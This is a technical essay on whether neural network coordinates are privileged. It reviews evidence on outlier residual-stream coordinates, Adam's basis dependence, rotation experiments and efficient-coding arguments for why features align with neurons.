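Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary, because a feature should then usually point in no particular direction relative to them. In a stream with d dimensions, it would contribute about 1/√d of its strength to a typical coordinate. With 1,280 dimensions that is about one thirty-sixth, so a very strong feature should raise many coordinates a little.

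In 2023 Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier, and the number increased in later layers.

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a list of numbers with mean μ, it is

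kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

Here, kurtosis is computed over the 1,280 coordinates of the residual stream at one token. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Adding a single outlier of 20 standard deviations to 1,279 Gaussian values raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

An unprivileged stream should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian, if its features point in random directions. A standard way to choose a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector to length 1, so in many dimensions the coordinates look like a Gaussian sample. Multiplying such a sample by a feature's value leaves it Gaussian, and so does adding the samples for several features. The coordinates of the whole stream vector should therefore look Gaussian too. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many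 tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

Rotation spreads each outlier across all the coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to remove outliers from trained language models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers, whose narrow range makes extreme values hard to represent.

A score well above 3 on this test is evidence that the coordinate axes are special, but a score of 3 does not prove that they are ordinary, since the features' own values might be Gaussian. The test also cannot detect special directions that do not lie along an axis, such as LayerNorm's all-ones direction. Moving along that direction adds the same number to every coordinate, and the formula removes this change when it subtracts the mean.

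### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm is the only step in the forward computation that depends on the stream's axes, so Elhage and colleagues tested whether it causes the outliers. They trained a model that instead used a version of RMSNorm with a single scale. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails at least as heavy, so the outliers don't require mean subtraction or per-coordinate gains.

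Another hypothesis, from Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein, was that the model keeps large and small features in separate coordinates to avoid rounding errors. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small one's digits. If the hypothesis is right, rotating a trained model should damage it. Elhage and colleagues rotated the RMSNorm model with random orthogonal matrices. Its test loss, about 3.02 before rotation, changed by much less than it varies between models trained from different random seeds.

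Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing back, so the layers worked in one common set of coordinates while the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared coordinates. Both models reached essentially the same loss as an ordinary one.

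In both models, the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the coordinates in which the layers computed had heavy tails, about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. In the independent-rotations model, those coordinates had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers.

This is strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis. Contributions of different sizes add up in the stream, so rounding errors there should have favoured the stream's own axes. Instead, the outliers followed the coordinates in which the layers' weights were stored, and appeared only when many layers shared those coordinates. The equal losses also show that a transformer of this size can learn just as well without outlier coordinates in its stream.

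### Why Adam is the suspect

Something in training must treat the stored coordinates differently from other directions. Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models, does so explicitly. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient g, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

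−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is simply the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η.

If two weights have gradient (3, 4), gradient descent moves them along −(3, 4), and Adam's first step is −(η, η). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent moves along −(5, 0), which is the same step in the new coordinates. Adam's first step becomes −(η, 0), which is −(0.6η, 0.8η) in the original coordinates, so changing the axes alone has changed the step.

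Gradient descent preserves the architecture's rotational symmetry throughout training. If the starting weights are rotated, every step rotates with them, and training ends at a rotated copy of the same model. Starting weights usually come from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction, so every trained model is exactly as likely as each of its rotated copies, and there is no systematic reason for features to align with the axes. Adam's steps also transform with the weights when coordinates are relabelled or their signs are flipped, but not under general rotations.

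Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the outliers because they had ruled out the alternatives they knew of, but they said this was not proof. A later experiment tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once using gradient descent with momentum. The kurtosis rose more than 100 above the Gaussian value of 3 in the Adam run but stayed at about 3 in the other. The second run needed roughly 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so a worse model cannot explain the lack of outliers.

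That result makes Adam the best-supported explanation, but it comes from one very small model and doesn't explain how scaling individual weights produces enormous stream coordinates. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that Adam's separate scaling of the MLP output weights may play a part. If a few neurons supplied most of what reaches a stream coordinate, that coordinate might reflect what those neurons respond to.

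Some optimisers are sensitive to the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a simplified model, a product of two matrices, whose loss stays the same when one orthogonal matrix rotates both factors. Gradient descent, momentum, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with a shared scale all preserve this symmetry, but standard Adam and RMSProp do not. The model has no residual stream, so these results identify optimisers worth testing on transformers but do not establish which of them produce outliers.

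Measurements during training also suggest that the effect is learned. De Varda and colleagues repeated their coordinate-matching test on pairs of Pythia language models that differed in random seed and data order, at 29 points in training and five model sizes. At the start, the models' own axes matched better than randomly rotated ones by a correlation of 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, this advantage had grown to 0.014, with most of the increase coming after about step 30,000 of 143,000. The effect is small, but it grew in every size of model.

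### Do separately trained models share their axes?

If training made each coordinate strongly special, and in the same way each time, two models trained from different seeds might have the same axes in a different order. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. McCann fitted the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto another's, for eight pairs of models at seven points along the stream.

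Without the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model worked badly on the others. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, compared with 0.85 to 0.99 with the rotation. McCann concludes that such models have the same features in randomly rotated coordinates.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they appear. In a companion experiment on a tiny transformer that checks brackets, McCann fed the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Its reconstructions scored 0.94 to 0.98, close to the 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations, so a high score requires little more than a matching covariance. A stricter test measures whether individual autoencoder features activate on the same text in both Pythia models. Rotation raised their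 average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which suggests that a rotation accounts for a good part of the difference between the models, but not all of it.

McCann also asked whether the fitted rotations looked random. The squared distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix I, summed over all entries, is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries).

A random rotation in many dimensions has a diagonal sum close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The average was 31.99. The rotations' eigenvalues were also distributed like those of uniformly random rotations.

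Neither result is enough to show that the models' axes are unrelated. A matrix that only shuffled the 512 coordinates would usually also lie about 32 from the identity and have almost evenly spread eigenvalues. The distance to the closest relabelling of the coordinates is more informative. It would have been zero if the models differed only by a relabelling, but it was 29.6, about the distance expected between a random rotation and its closest relabelling.

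The axes of separately trained models therefore do not correspond one to one. This is compatible with the slight agreement that de Varda and colleagues measured, because McCann's distance sums over all 512 coordinates, and a few matching ones would barely change it. Coordinate 100 in one model is probably unrelated to coordinate 100 in a retrained copy.

### Directions fixed by outputs and data

The rotation argument requires every matrix that touches the stream to be free to change. If the unembedding stays fixed, rotating the stream alone changes the scores, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out. Several of McCann's bracket-checking transformers, for example, shared the same frozen input and output weights. A steering vector is a direction added to the stream to alter behaviour. A vector for bracket depth, which the frozen output weights read directly, had nearly the same effect across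 these models, but a vector for a property internal to the middle layers transferred badly.

Even in a model that one can rotate freely, some directions matter because of how later layers use them. The score of token i is uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and h is the residual stream vector. Moving h along uᵢ raises the token's score more than an equal move in any other direction. Rotating the model turns uᵢ and h together and preserves their dot product, so this direction is special because of the model's weights, regardless of the coordinates.

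In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) argues that the row for the token a model is about to predict organises the rest of the stream. This direction changes with the content, so if the next token is "Paris", it is the row for "Paris". In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed the component along this direction and sorted what remained by how much it varied between prompts.

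In ten of the models, Guda then scrambled selected groups of directions at about 70% of the model's depth throughout generation. Scrambling the most variable group changed the response after an average of 1.17 tokens, compared with 5.63 for the next most variable group and 22.86 for a random 12-dimensional group.

These experiments show that the most variable directions affect the output soonest, but they do not establish that the predicted token organises those directions. Scrambling directions that vary a lot should do more damage than scrambling random ones, whatever the first step of the procedure removed. The predicted token's direction lies at 84 to 87 degrees to the main directions of variation, so removing it should leave them mostly unchanged. Guda did find that local clustering of the activations changed more steeply from group to group than when variance alone determined the order.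 Guda lists as an open test whether another token's direction would give the same result.

The data can also make directions special, because a model's inputs determine which directions vary most. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream to line up with these directions, then deleted the least variable ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its average performance on standard tasks. These directions depend on the text used to measure the variation, whereas the outlier coordinates come from how the optimiser treats the stored axes.

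### Outliers and interpretable features

An outlier coordinate may not correspond to a feature, because the kurtosis test measures only the size of its values. A coordinate could have enormous values on almost every token and indicate nothing about the text. It could also combine several features, since the residual stream would probably hold features in superposition even if every MLP neuron were monosemantic.

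In 12 language models, De Varda and colleagues measured how well the single best coordinate of the residual stream tracked properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how strongly a word evoked sight or sound. Correlations were higher with the models' own axes than with randomly rotated ones, by an average of 0.018 to 0.054 depending on the property. They also searched for the rotation whose axes tracked these properties best, and it clearly beat the original axes in all 12 models. So the coordinates carry slightly more readable information than arbitrary directions do, but most of the readable structure in the stream does not lie along them.

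## Why features gain from lining up with neurons

Features tend to align with the axes only if that lowers the training loss, even in a layer with special axes and enough neurons for every feature. Whether alignment lowers the loss depends on what the loss penalises and what the network has to compute.

### The cost of keeping mixed neurons positive

For example, a layer of two neurons with non-negative activations might represent two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. We can measure the layer's activity by summing the squared activations and averaging over inputs. If each feature has its own neuron, each neuron contributes 1/3 and the total is 2/3.

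Now mix the features at 45 degrees. The combination (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is never negative, but (x₁ − x₂)/√2 falls to −1/√2 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The smallest constant that prevents this is 1/√2, so the two neurons are

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/√2.

Each has a mean square of 7/12, for a total of 7/6. The next layer can recover both features exactly from either code, but the mixed code uses 75% more activity.

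The mean square of an activation is its variance plus the square of its mean. Rotation leaves the total variance at 1/6, so the increase in the total mean square comes entirely from the means, which are 1/2 for the aligned neurons and about 0.71 for the mixed ones.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version. Their features e₁, e₂, … are independent, with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Neuron j computes Mⱼ₁e₁ + Mⱼ₂e₂ + … plus a constant. Because the features are independent, they can all push the neuron down at once, so the constant must be at least a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …). The proof holds the neurons' total variance at some value C, since otherwise the cheapest solution would be to switch every neuron off. The lowest possible activity for a given M is then

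(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second term is zero exactly when each neuron has a nonzero weight on at most one feature. In the example above, the first term is 2/3 and mixing adds 1/2.

A second theorem replaces the fixed variance with a more natural requirement. The next layer must use readout weights of a fixed total size to reconstruct an input in which the features lie along perpendicular directions. Aligned codes are again the most efficient, even though the layer never receives the features separately. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why brains contain specialised cells, such as the grid cells that track an animal's position.

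Whittington and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent features. The neurons specialised in single features when the networks had nonnegative activations, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, but still mixed features if any one of the three was missing.

ReLU also makes activations sparse, but sparsity alone does not seem to explain the alignment, because a penalty on the sum of absolute activations did not align these features. For two features uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, that sum averages 0.50 in an aligned code and 0.47 in one mixed at 45 degrees, so the penalty slightly favours mixing. This result depends on the features being dense. If only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, the sum is 1 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the mixed one, so the penalty favours alignment. In a separate test with six mutually exclusive categories,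 the same penalty produced neurons that each responded to one category.

### Why the joint range matters

Most real features are not independent. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions, for any dataset, under which it is optimal to encode features in separate neurons. In its setting, a layer with more neurons than features encodes the features linearly, with nonnegative activations, and a linear readout recovers them perfectly. The loss is the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of squared weights.

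Let s̄ⱼ be feature j minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The theorem states that the best code gives each neuron at most one feature if and only if, for every set of weights w that mixes features,

(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

where the minima and the averages ⟨ ⟩ run over the dataset. The inequality compares one mixed neuron with a set of separate neurons that carry the same features at the same strengths. On the left are the square of the constant that the mixed neuron needs and the contribution of correlations to its variance. On the right are the squares of the constants that the separate neurons need. The weight penalty λ does not appear. For features of given strengths, the weight cost is lowest whenever their directions are at right angles, whether or not they lie along the axes.

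The joint range of the features determines min w·s̄, the lowest value that the mixture reaches. Suppose two features take the value pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. They are uncorrelated, but they never reach their lowest value, −1, together. If each neuron represents one feature, each needs a constant of 1, and their total activity is 3. Mixing the features at 45 degrees lowers each neuron's constant to 0.71 and the total activity to 2.

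Conversely, giving features separate neurons can be optimal even when the features are dependent. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree on 80% of inputs. Their correlation is 0.6, but all four combinations occur. If activity can't be negative, the total mean squared activity is 1 with separate neurons and 1.5 with neurons mixed at 45 degrees. Dorrell and colleagues prove that separation is always optimal when every combination of the features' extreme values occurs in the data. Independent features with a limited range always meet this condition, but independence is much stronger than necessary.

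The theorem's conclusion does not depend on how often each combination of features occurs, which is implausible for very rare combinations. In one experiment, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. The network separated the two features when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily. With a smaller penalty, it mixed the features and reconstructed the rare corner badly.

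The argument still holds for sparse features, even though they are rarely active together. The combinations that matter most for them are those in which one feature is active without the other, and these are common enough. Take two independent features that are each 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. With separate neurons, the mean squared activation, summed over both neurons, is 0.02. In a linear code mixed at 45 degrees, the neuron that carries the difference needs a constant of 0.71 on every input to allow for the 1% on which the second feature is active. This raises the total to 0.52, 26 times as much.

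The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks, with penalties on activity and weights, to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. The hidden neurons separated these two variables when the data included every combination of their values. Removing corner combinations from the data mixed them much more than adding correlations that left the range intact.

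The features also reached these layers either separately or along directions at right angles. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended the theorem to inputs whose feature directions overlap. The weight penalty then pulls the codes of overlapping features towards each other, which can make mixing optimal where separation would otherwise be optimal, or the reverse. They also showed that if the neurons' response patterns differ enough, every optimal code contains the same set of neurons. The nonnegativity constraint then removes all freedom to rotate the code.

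### What a pair of ReLUs can avoid

All the proofs about separating features assume that each neuron's activation is a linear function of the features plus a constant. Whittington and colleagues originally published their second theorem without this condition. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and the corrected version includes a counterexample.

This example has two independent features, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between −1 and 1. Its four neurons hold ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Subtracting ReLU(−u) from ReLU(u) gives u exactly, and the same works for v, so no neuron needs an added constant to avoid going negative. Every neuron mixes the two features, yet the average activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size.

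In the counterexample, mixing and alignment have equal activity energy, since the unmixed neurons ReLU(e₁), ReLU(−e₁), ReLU(e₂) and ReLU(−e₂) also total 2/3. This is still a serious gap in the energy argument, because a real ReLU layer can use such opposite-sign pairs, and for features like these the activity energy then has no preferred axes.

The gap is probably smaller for sparse features. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that it is efficient to split a dense variable between two opposite neurons but to keep a sparse one in a single neuron. The readout weights can also matter when two codes have the same activity. In the opening example, splitting (x₁ − x₂)/√2 between two neurons, instead of adding a constant, lowers the mixed code's activity to 2/3, the same as the aligned code's. But the sum of squared readout weights rises from 2 to 3, so weight decay would favour the aligned code over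 the mixed one.

### Removing interference with a threshold

Alignment can also help even without a penalty on activity. An MLP neuron reads from the residual stream, where feature directions probably overlap. Suppose a neuron reads along the direction of feature 1, feature 2 overlaps with it by 0.2, and each feature has value 1 when active. The neuron's input is x₁ + 0.2x₂, so when only feature 2 is active, a ReLU neuron outputs 0.2 when it should output 0. A bias of −0.2 removes this error. When only feature 1 is active, the neuron then outputs 0.8, which the next layer can multiply by 1.25 to restore the correct value.

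This works less well if the neuron also represents feature 3, which overlaps with feature 4. The input becomes x₁ + x₃ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₄, and the bias must be −0.4 to remove the false signal when features 2 and 4 are both active. The same bias applies whether one or both of the neuron's own features are active, so the neuron outputs 0.6 when one of them has the value 1 and 1.6 when both do. No single multiplier can restore these outputs to 1 and 2.

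Thresholding is imperfect even for a neuron with one feature. With a bias of −0.2, the neuron does not respond to feature 1 at a value of 0.15, and three overlapping features active together can still produce a false signal. Thresholding therefore suits sparse features, few of which are active at once.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found biases that fit this account. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers with a random matrix and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. Neurons that responded to one feature had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. The researchers later used this pattern to steer training.

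However, networks with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons reached similar losses when recovering the features, so thresholding gave alignment no clear overall advantage in this task. When Jermyn and colleagues instead trained networks to output the features' absolute values, the more monosemantic networks reached a lower loss.

### Computing with one feature at a time

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly:

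|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x is 3, the neurons output 3 and 0, and if x is −3, they output 0 and 3.

The mixed neurons in the counterexample store e₁ and e₂ perfectly, but a linear readout cannot compute |e₁| from them. Each of the four neurons has activations that add up to 0.71 across the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and also across (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any linear readout, with or without a constant, therefore gives the same total for both pairs, but the correct values of |e₁| total 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

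As a function of e₁ and e₂, |e₁| bends only along the line e₁ = 0. A ReLU neuron bends where its input crosses zero, and if it reads both features, that line is tilted. Other neurons would have to cancel the tilted bend, leaving only a linear contribution, so the required bend can come only from a neuron that reads e₁ alone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that a network with six neurons and three features learned exactly the expected pair of neurons for each feature.

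This incentive aligns neurons with the quantities to which the network needs to apply a nonlinear function, which may not be the original features. For example, if features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both are active, so it must take both as input. Even if "both active" counts as a new feature, the neuron still mixes x₁ and x₂. This may be why, when Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs to a five-layer ReLU network, the early layers had mixed neurons and only the later layers separated the original features.

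### Escape into the linear range

Features gain least from lining up with neurons when the task does not need the nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron whose input is never negative behaves as if it had no activation function. In the mixed code from the opening example, a layer can rotate two features by 45 degrees and add a bias of 0.71 to the second neuron, so that its ReLUs change nothing on any input that occurs. The next layer can then recover the features by subtracting the bias and reversing the rotation.

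ReLU would rule out general rotations if they had to work for every possible vector, but a network only has to work on the inputs it gets. With large enough biases, it can use any invertible change of axes for those inputs. These biases increase the loss only if training includes an activity penalty.

Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem with a toy network trained only to reproduce its input through a hidden ReLU layer. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive and the neurons behaved linearly. Removing the biases did not reliably prevent this, because a network with enough features can simulate a bias. For example, the sum of 100 independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.9. A neuron that gives each feature a weight of 0.02 receives an almost constant input of about 1.

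Jermyn and colleagues saw something similar in part of a layer. Even their most monosemantic networks still had about 65 polysemantic neurons with positive biases, which mainly computed a linear function of the 64 inputs.

### Which premises hold in a GELU transformer

Nonnegativity nearly holds. GELU's lowest output is about −0.17, so a GELU neuron cannot carry large negative values. A SwiGLU neuron can.

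Unlike ReLU, GELU is almost linear near zero, with slope 1/2, so an input of 0.01 gives 0.00504. A network could therefore avoid the nonlinearity, without any positive bias, by shrinking a layer's inputs until they all fall in this region and enlarging the outputs afterwards. Weight decay would discourage the large output weights that this requires.

The activity cost is mostly absent in machine learning, where Whittington and colleagues note that penalties on activations are less common than penalties on weights. In the linear theory, weight decay does not favor alignment either, because the weight cost is just as low for a rotated code as for an aligned one. The energy argument therefore explains aligned features well in networks trained with an activity penalty, but it gives little reason to expect them in an ordinary language model.

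Some pairs of features can take every combination of values, and others cannot. A text can be in French or not, and about cooking or not, in any combination, but a word cannot be a plural noun without being a noun. If 10% of words are nouns and half of these are plural, separate neurons for "noun" and "plural noun" have a combined average activity of 0.15. Neurons for "singular noun" and "plural noun" have a combined average of only 0.10, although the "singular noun" neuron represents "noun" minus "plural noun" rather than a single original feature. Without a list of a model's features, we cannot tell how common such cases are.

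Thresholding and computation don't depend on any of these premises, so they are more plausible incentives in a language model. But GELU weakens the threshold. In the earlier example, a bias of −0.2 removed a false signal of 0.2 from a ReLU neuron. In a GELU neuron with the same bias, the false signal still raises the output by 0.08, from −0.08 to 0. Multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by 20 reduces this change to about 0.0001. A GELU neuron can therefore act as a sharp threshold or almost as a straight line, depending on how large its weights become during training.

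## Experiments that change the activation function or rotate the layer

Thresholding and computation could lead features to align with neurons, but only experiments can show whether this happens in trained networks. One test is to rotate a layer's activations and check whether the new coordinates are harder to interpret than the neurons. Another is to change the activation function and see whether the alignment changes.

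### Counting concept detectors under rotation

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues scored how closely each neuron in an image model matches a concept from a fixed list, using images in which people had labelled the concepts. They counted a neuron as interpretable if the match was close enough. They then rotated the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and scored the new coordinates in the same way. The rotated coordinates carry the same information, so if the neuron axes were arbitrary, about as many rotated coordinates as neurons should match a concept.

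They rotated the axes gradually, by a fraction α of a random rotation Q. For example, if Q rotated a plane by 90 degrees, α = 0.5 would rotate it by 45 degrees. The number of interpretable coordinates fell as α increased.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out whether ReLU was responsible. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was a ResNet-50, whose blocks add their outputs to a running set of activations, much as transformer layers do, but apply a ReLU after each addition. The second was a ResNet-50 without these final ReLUs. The third was a ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also has no activation function at that point.

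In the ordinary ResNet-50, the number of coordinates that matched a concept fell as the axes rotated. It stayed about the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt. Neurons were therefore easier to interpret than random directions only where an activation function had acted on them.

The two versions of ResNet-50 make the fairer comparison, because a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways. But both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable coordinates in every basis, including their own, so their counts could not fall as far. A low starting count does not explain the rise in the ConvNeXt, though it is unclear why random directions should match concepts better than neurons do. The method also depends on its list of concepts, so it would miss a neuron with a clear meaning that is not on the list.

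### Retraining after a rotation

Network dissection rotates only a copy of the activations. Godfrey and colleagues also rotated a layer inside a working network and tested whether the later layers could adapt. They used a five-layer image classifier with no residual connections, trained to about 87% accuracy on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix, which changed the layer's output just before the ReLU. They then froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data.

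In one version, the matrix relabelled the neurons and rescaled them by random positive factors. This change belongs to ReLU's intertwiner group, so the next layer can undo it exactly. In the other version, the matrix was a random rotation. Over ten trials, the relabelled and rescaled networks lost much less accuracy than the rotated ones.

The algebra rules out exact recovery from a random rotation, but it does not predict how much accuracy a network loses on real images after retraining. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found that retraining did not produce a substitute that worked nearly as well as the original. They started from a classifier of the same type with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

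Accuracy fell substantially, and more so as the rotations reached later layers. Freezing the same layers at random starting weights and training only the rest raised the error by a similar amount, so rotating the trained layers was about as harmful as never training them. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, especially deep in the network.

These tests show that a trained layer's weights are adapted to its neuron axes, but not that each neuron carries one feature. A rotation before the ReLU could also destroy information in a layer of polysemantic neurons. The tests also do not show that one orientation is better than another for a network that can still learn, because a layer trained with the rotation from the start could have learned weights that cancel it.

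### Different networks, different neurons

If every network learned the same features and gave each its own neuron, networks trained from different random starting weights would have the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by pairing the neurons of two networks in the way that maximized the total correlation between partners. An average correlation of 1 would mean that the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

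One experiment used pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with layers up to 32 times their normal width. The average correlation stayed nearly constant as the width increased and remained far below 1. At every width except the narrowest, trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that successful weight averaging is weak evidence that two networks' neurons correspond. Earlier studies had suggested a closer correspondence, because researchers could reorder the neurons of one wide network to match another and then average the two sets of weights with little loss of accuracy. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also becomes less harmful with width when nobody reorders the neurons, and even when one of the two networks is random. Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise better.

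Godfrey and colleagues found more agreement with a different test. They took 32 pairs of classifiers with about 91% accuracy and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through an adjustable matrix. An unrestricted matrix nearly restored the original accuracy. A matrix that could only reorder and rescale neurons lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. Low-rank matrices did worse, although they had more adjustable parameters.

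Relabelling and rescaling neurons thus accounts for much of the difference between separately trained networks. The remaining gap suggests that some features are spread over different combinations of neurons. The two sets of results are compatible because a network can classify well even if its neurons match only roughly.

Godfrey and colleagues also ran this test with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. The loss from joining two networks was similar at every slope below 1 that they tried, but different at a slope of 1, where the function is a straight line. This fits the theory, since leaky ReLU allows the same changes of axes at every positive slope except 1.

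Brown and colleagues copied the early layers of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to considerably raise the correlation between the two networks' later neurons, in both ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. Both designs have a residual stream, so the frozen layers may fix coordinates that the later layers have to use. A privileged basis alone still allows many possible sets of neurons, and a network's early layers help determine which set it learns.

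### Applying tanh along other axes

A more direct test is to move the axes along which the activation function acts and train the network from the beginning. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with tanh. If b₁, b₂, … are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the function

f(x) = tanh(b₁ · x) b₁ + tanh(b₂ · x) b₂ + …

applies tanh along each of them. When they are the coordinate axes, f is the ordinary elementwise tanh. When they point elsewhere, f is the same function in a rotated position. Features that aligned with the coordinate axes for some other reason would stay there.

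Bird trained autoencoders on CIFAR and on MNIST's handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. In the main example, the compressed layer had 24 neurons. Bird tried to exclude every other source of special axes by using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, drawing the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution, and leaving out normalisation and weight penalties. Because the networks reconstruct images, they also have no output layer in which each neuron stands for one class.

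In the smaller models, no activation function came before the measured layer, so tanh could not have squashed the vectors towards the layer's axes. Any alignment had to come from training, which adjusted the earlier weights to suit the tanh that followed.

To measure alignment, Bird counted the activation vectors inside a cone extending 26 degrees around a chosen direction, and rotated the cone through every plane spanned by two of tanh's axes. Before training, the cone contained almost no vectors in any position. After training, the share of vectors inside it peaked when it pointed along one of these axes. The peaks reached around 90% of the test images in some planes but were close to zero in many others. In a 10-neuron model, scans along the coordinate axes and along random axes showed no comparable pattern, so the alignment had followed the activation function.

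A peak of 90% helps interpretation less than it appears to. If nearly all images produce vectors close to the same axis, one neuron dominates the layer's response to nearly all of them, and the vector's direction gives little information about how the images differ. Bird accepts that alignment across a whole dataset does not prove that single neurons represent concepts, and therefore also examined classes of images separately.

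One neuron in a larger CIFAR model was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses. Bird interprets this neuron as a detector of sky or water versus woodland. Bird picked such examples by hand and calls the findings preliminary. Several other neurons had almost the same responses as this one, and some showed no clear difference between classes.

Activation vectors sometimes gathered between the axes instead of along them, as in some planes of a larger MNIST model with the rotated tanh. This was more common when Bird gave the activation function a different number of special directions. For example, with 25 evenly spread directions in 24 dimensions, the vectors in a small CIFAR model gathered away from all 25. In larger models with the same kind of arrangement, the vectors aligned with the special directions.

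The activation function determines which directions are special, but a network may use either those directions or the directions between them. For example, a vector along the diagonal (1, 1) depends on the axes just as much as one along (1, 0), but it activates both neurons.

### Removing the special axes

Bird next compared the elementwise tanh with the isotropic tanh, which acts on a vector's length and has no special axes. The main comparison used five CIFAR autoencoders for each function, all with 18 neurons in the compressed layer and trained for 125 passes through the data. The two groups differed only in their activation function. Again, no activation function came before the measured layer.

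For each of the 153 planes containing two coordinate axes, Bird selected the activation vectors with more than 75% of their length in the plane, then overlaid all the planes to make a single picture of the layer. In the elementwise networks, most of these vectors gathered into narrow beams, usually along the axes or halfway between them, and the beams sharpened during training. In the isotropic networks, the vectors stayed spread out.

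The number of selected vectors rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the elementwise networks but stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic ones. A vector close to one axis counts once for each of the 17 planes that contain that axis, so the larger count includes the same image more than once, though the contrast is still large.

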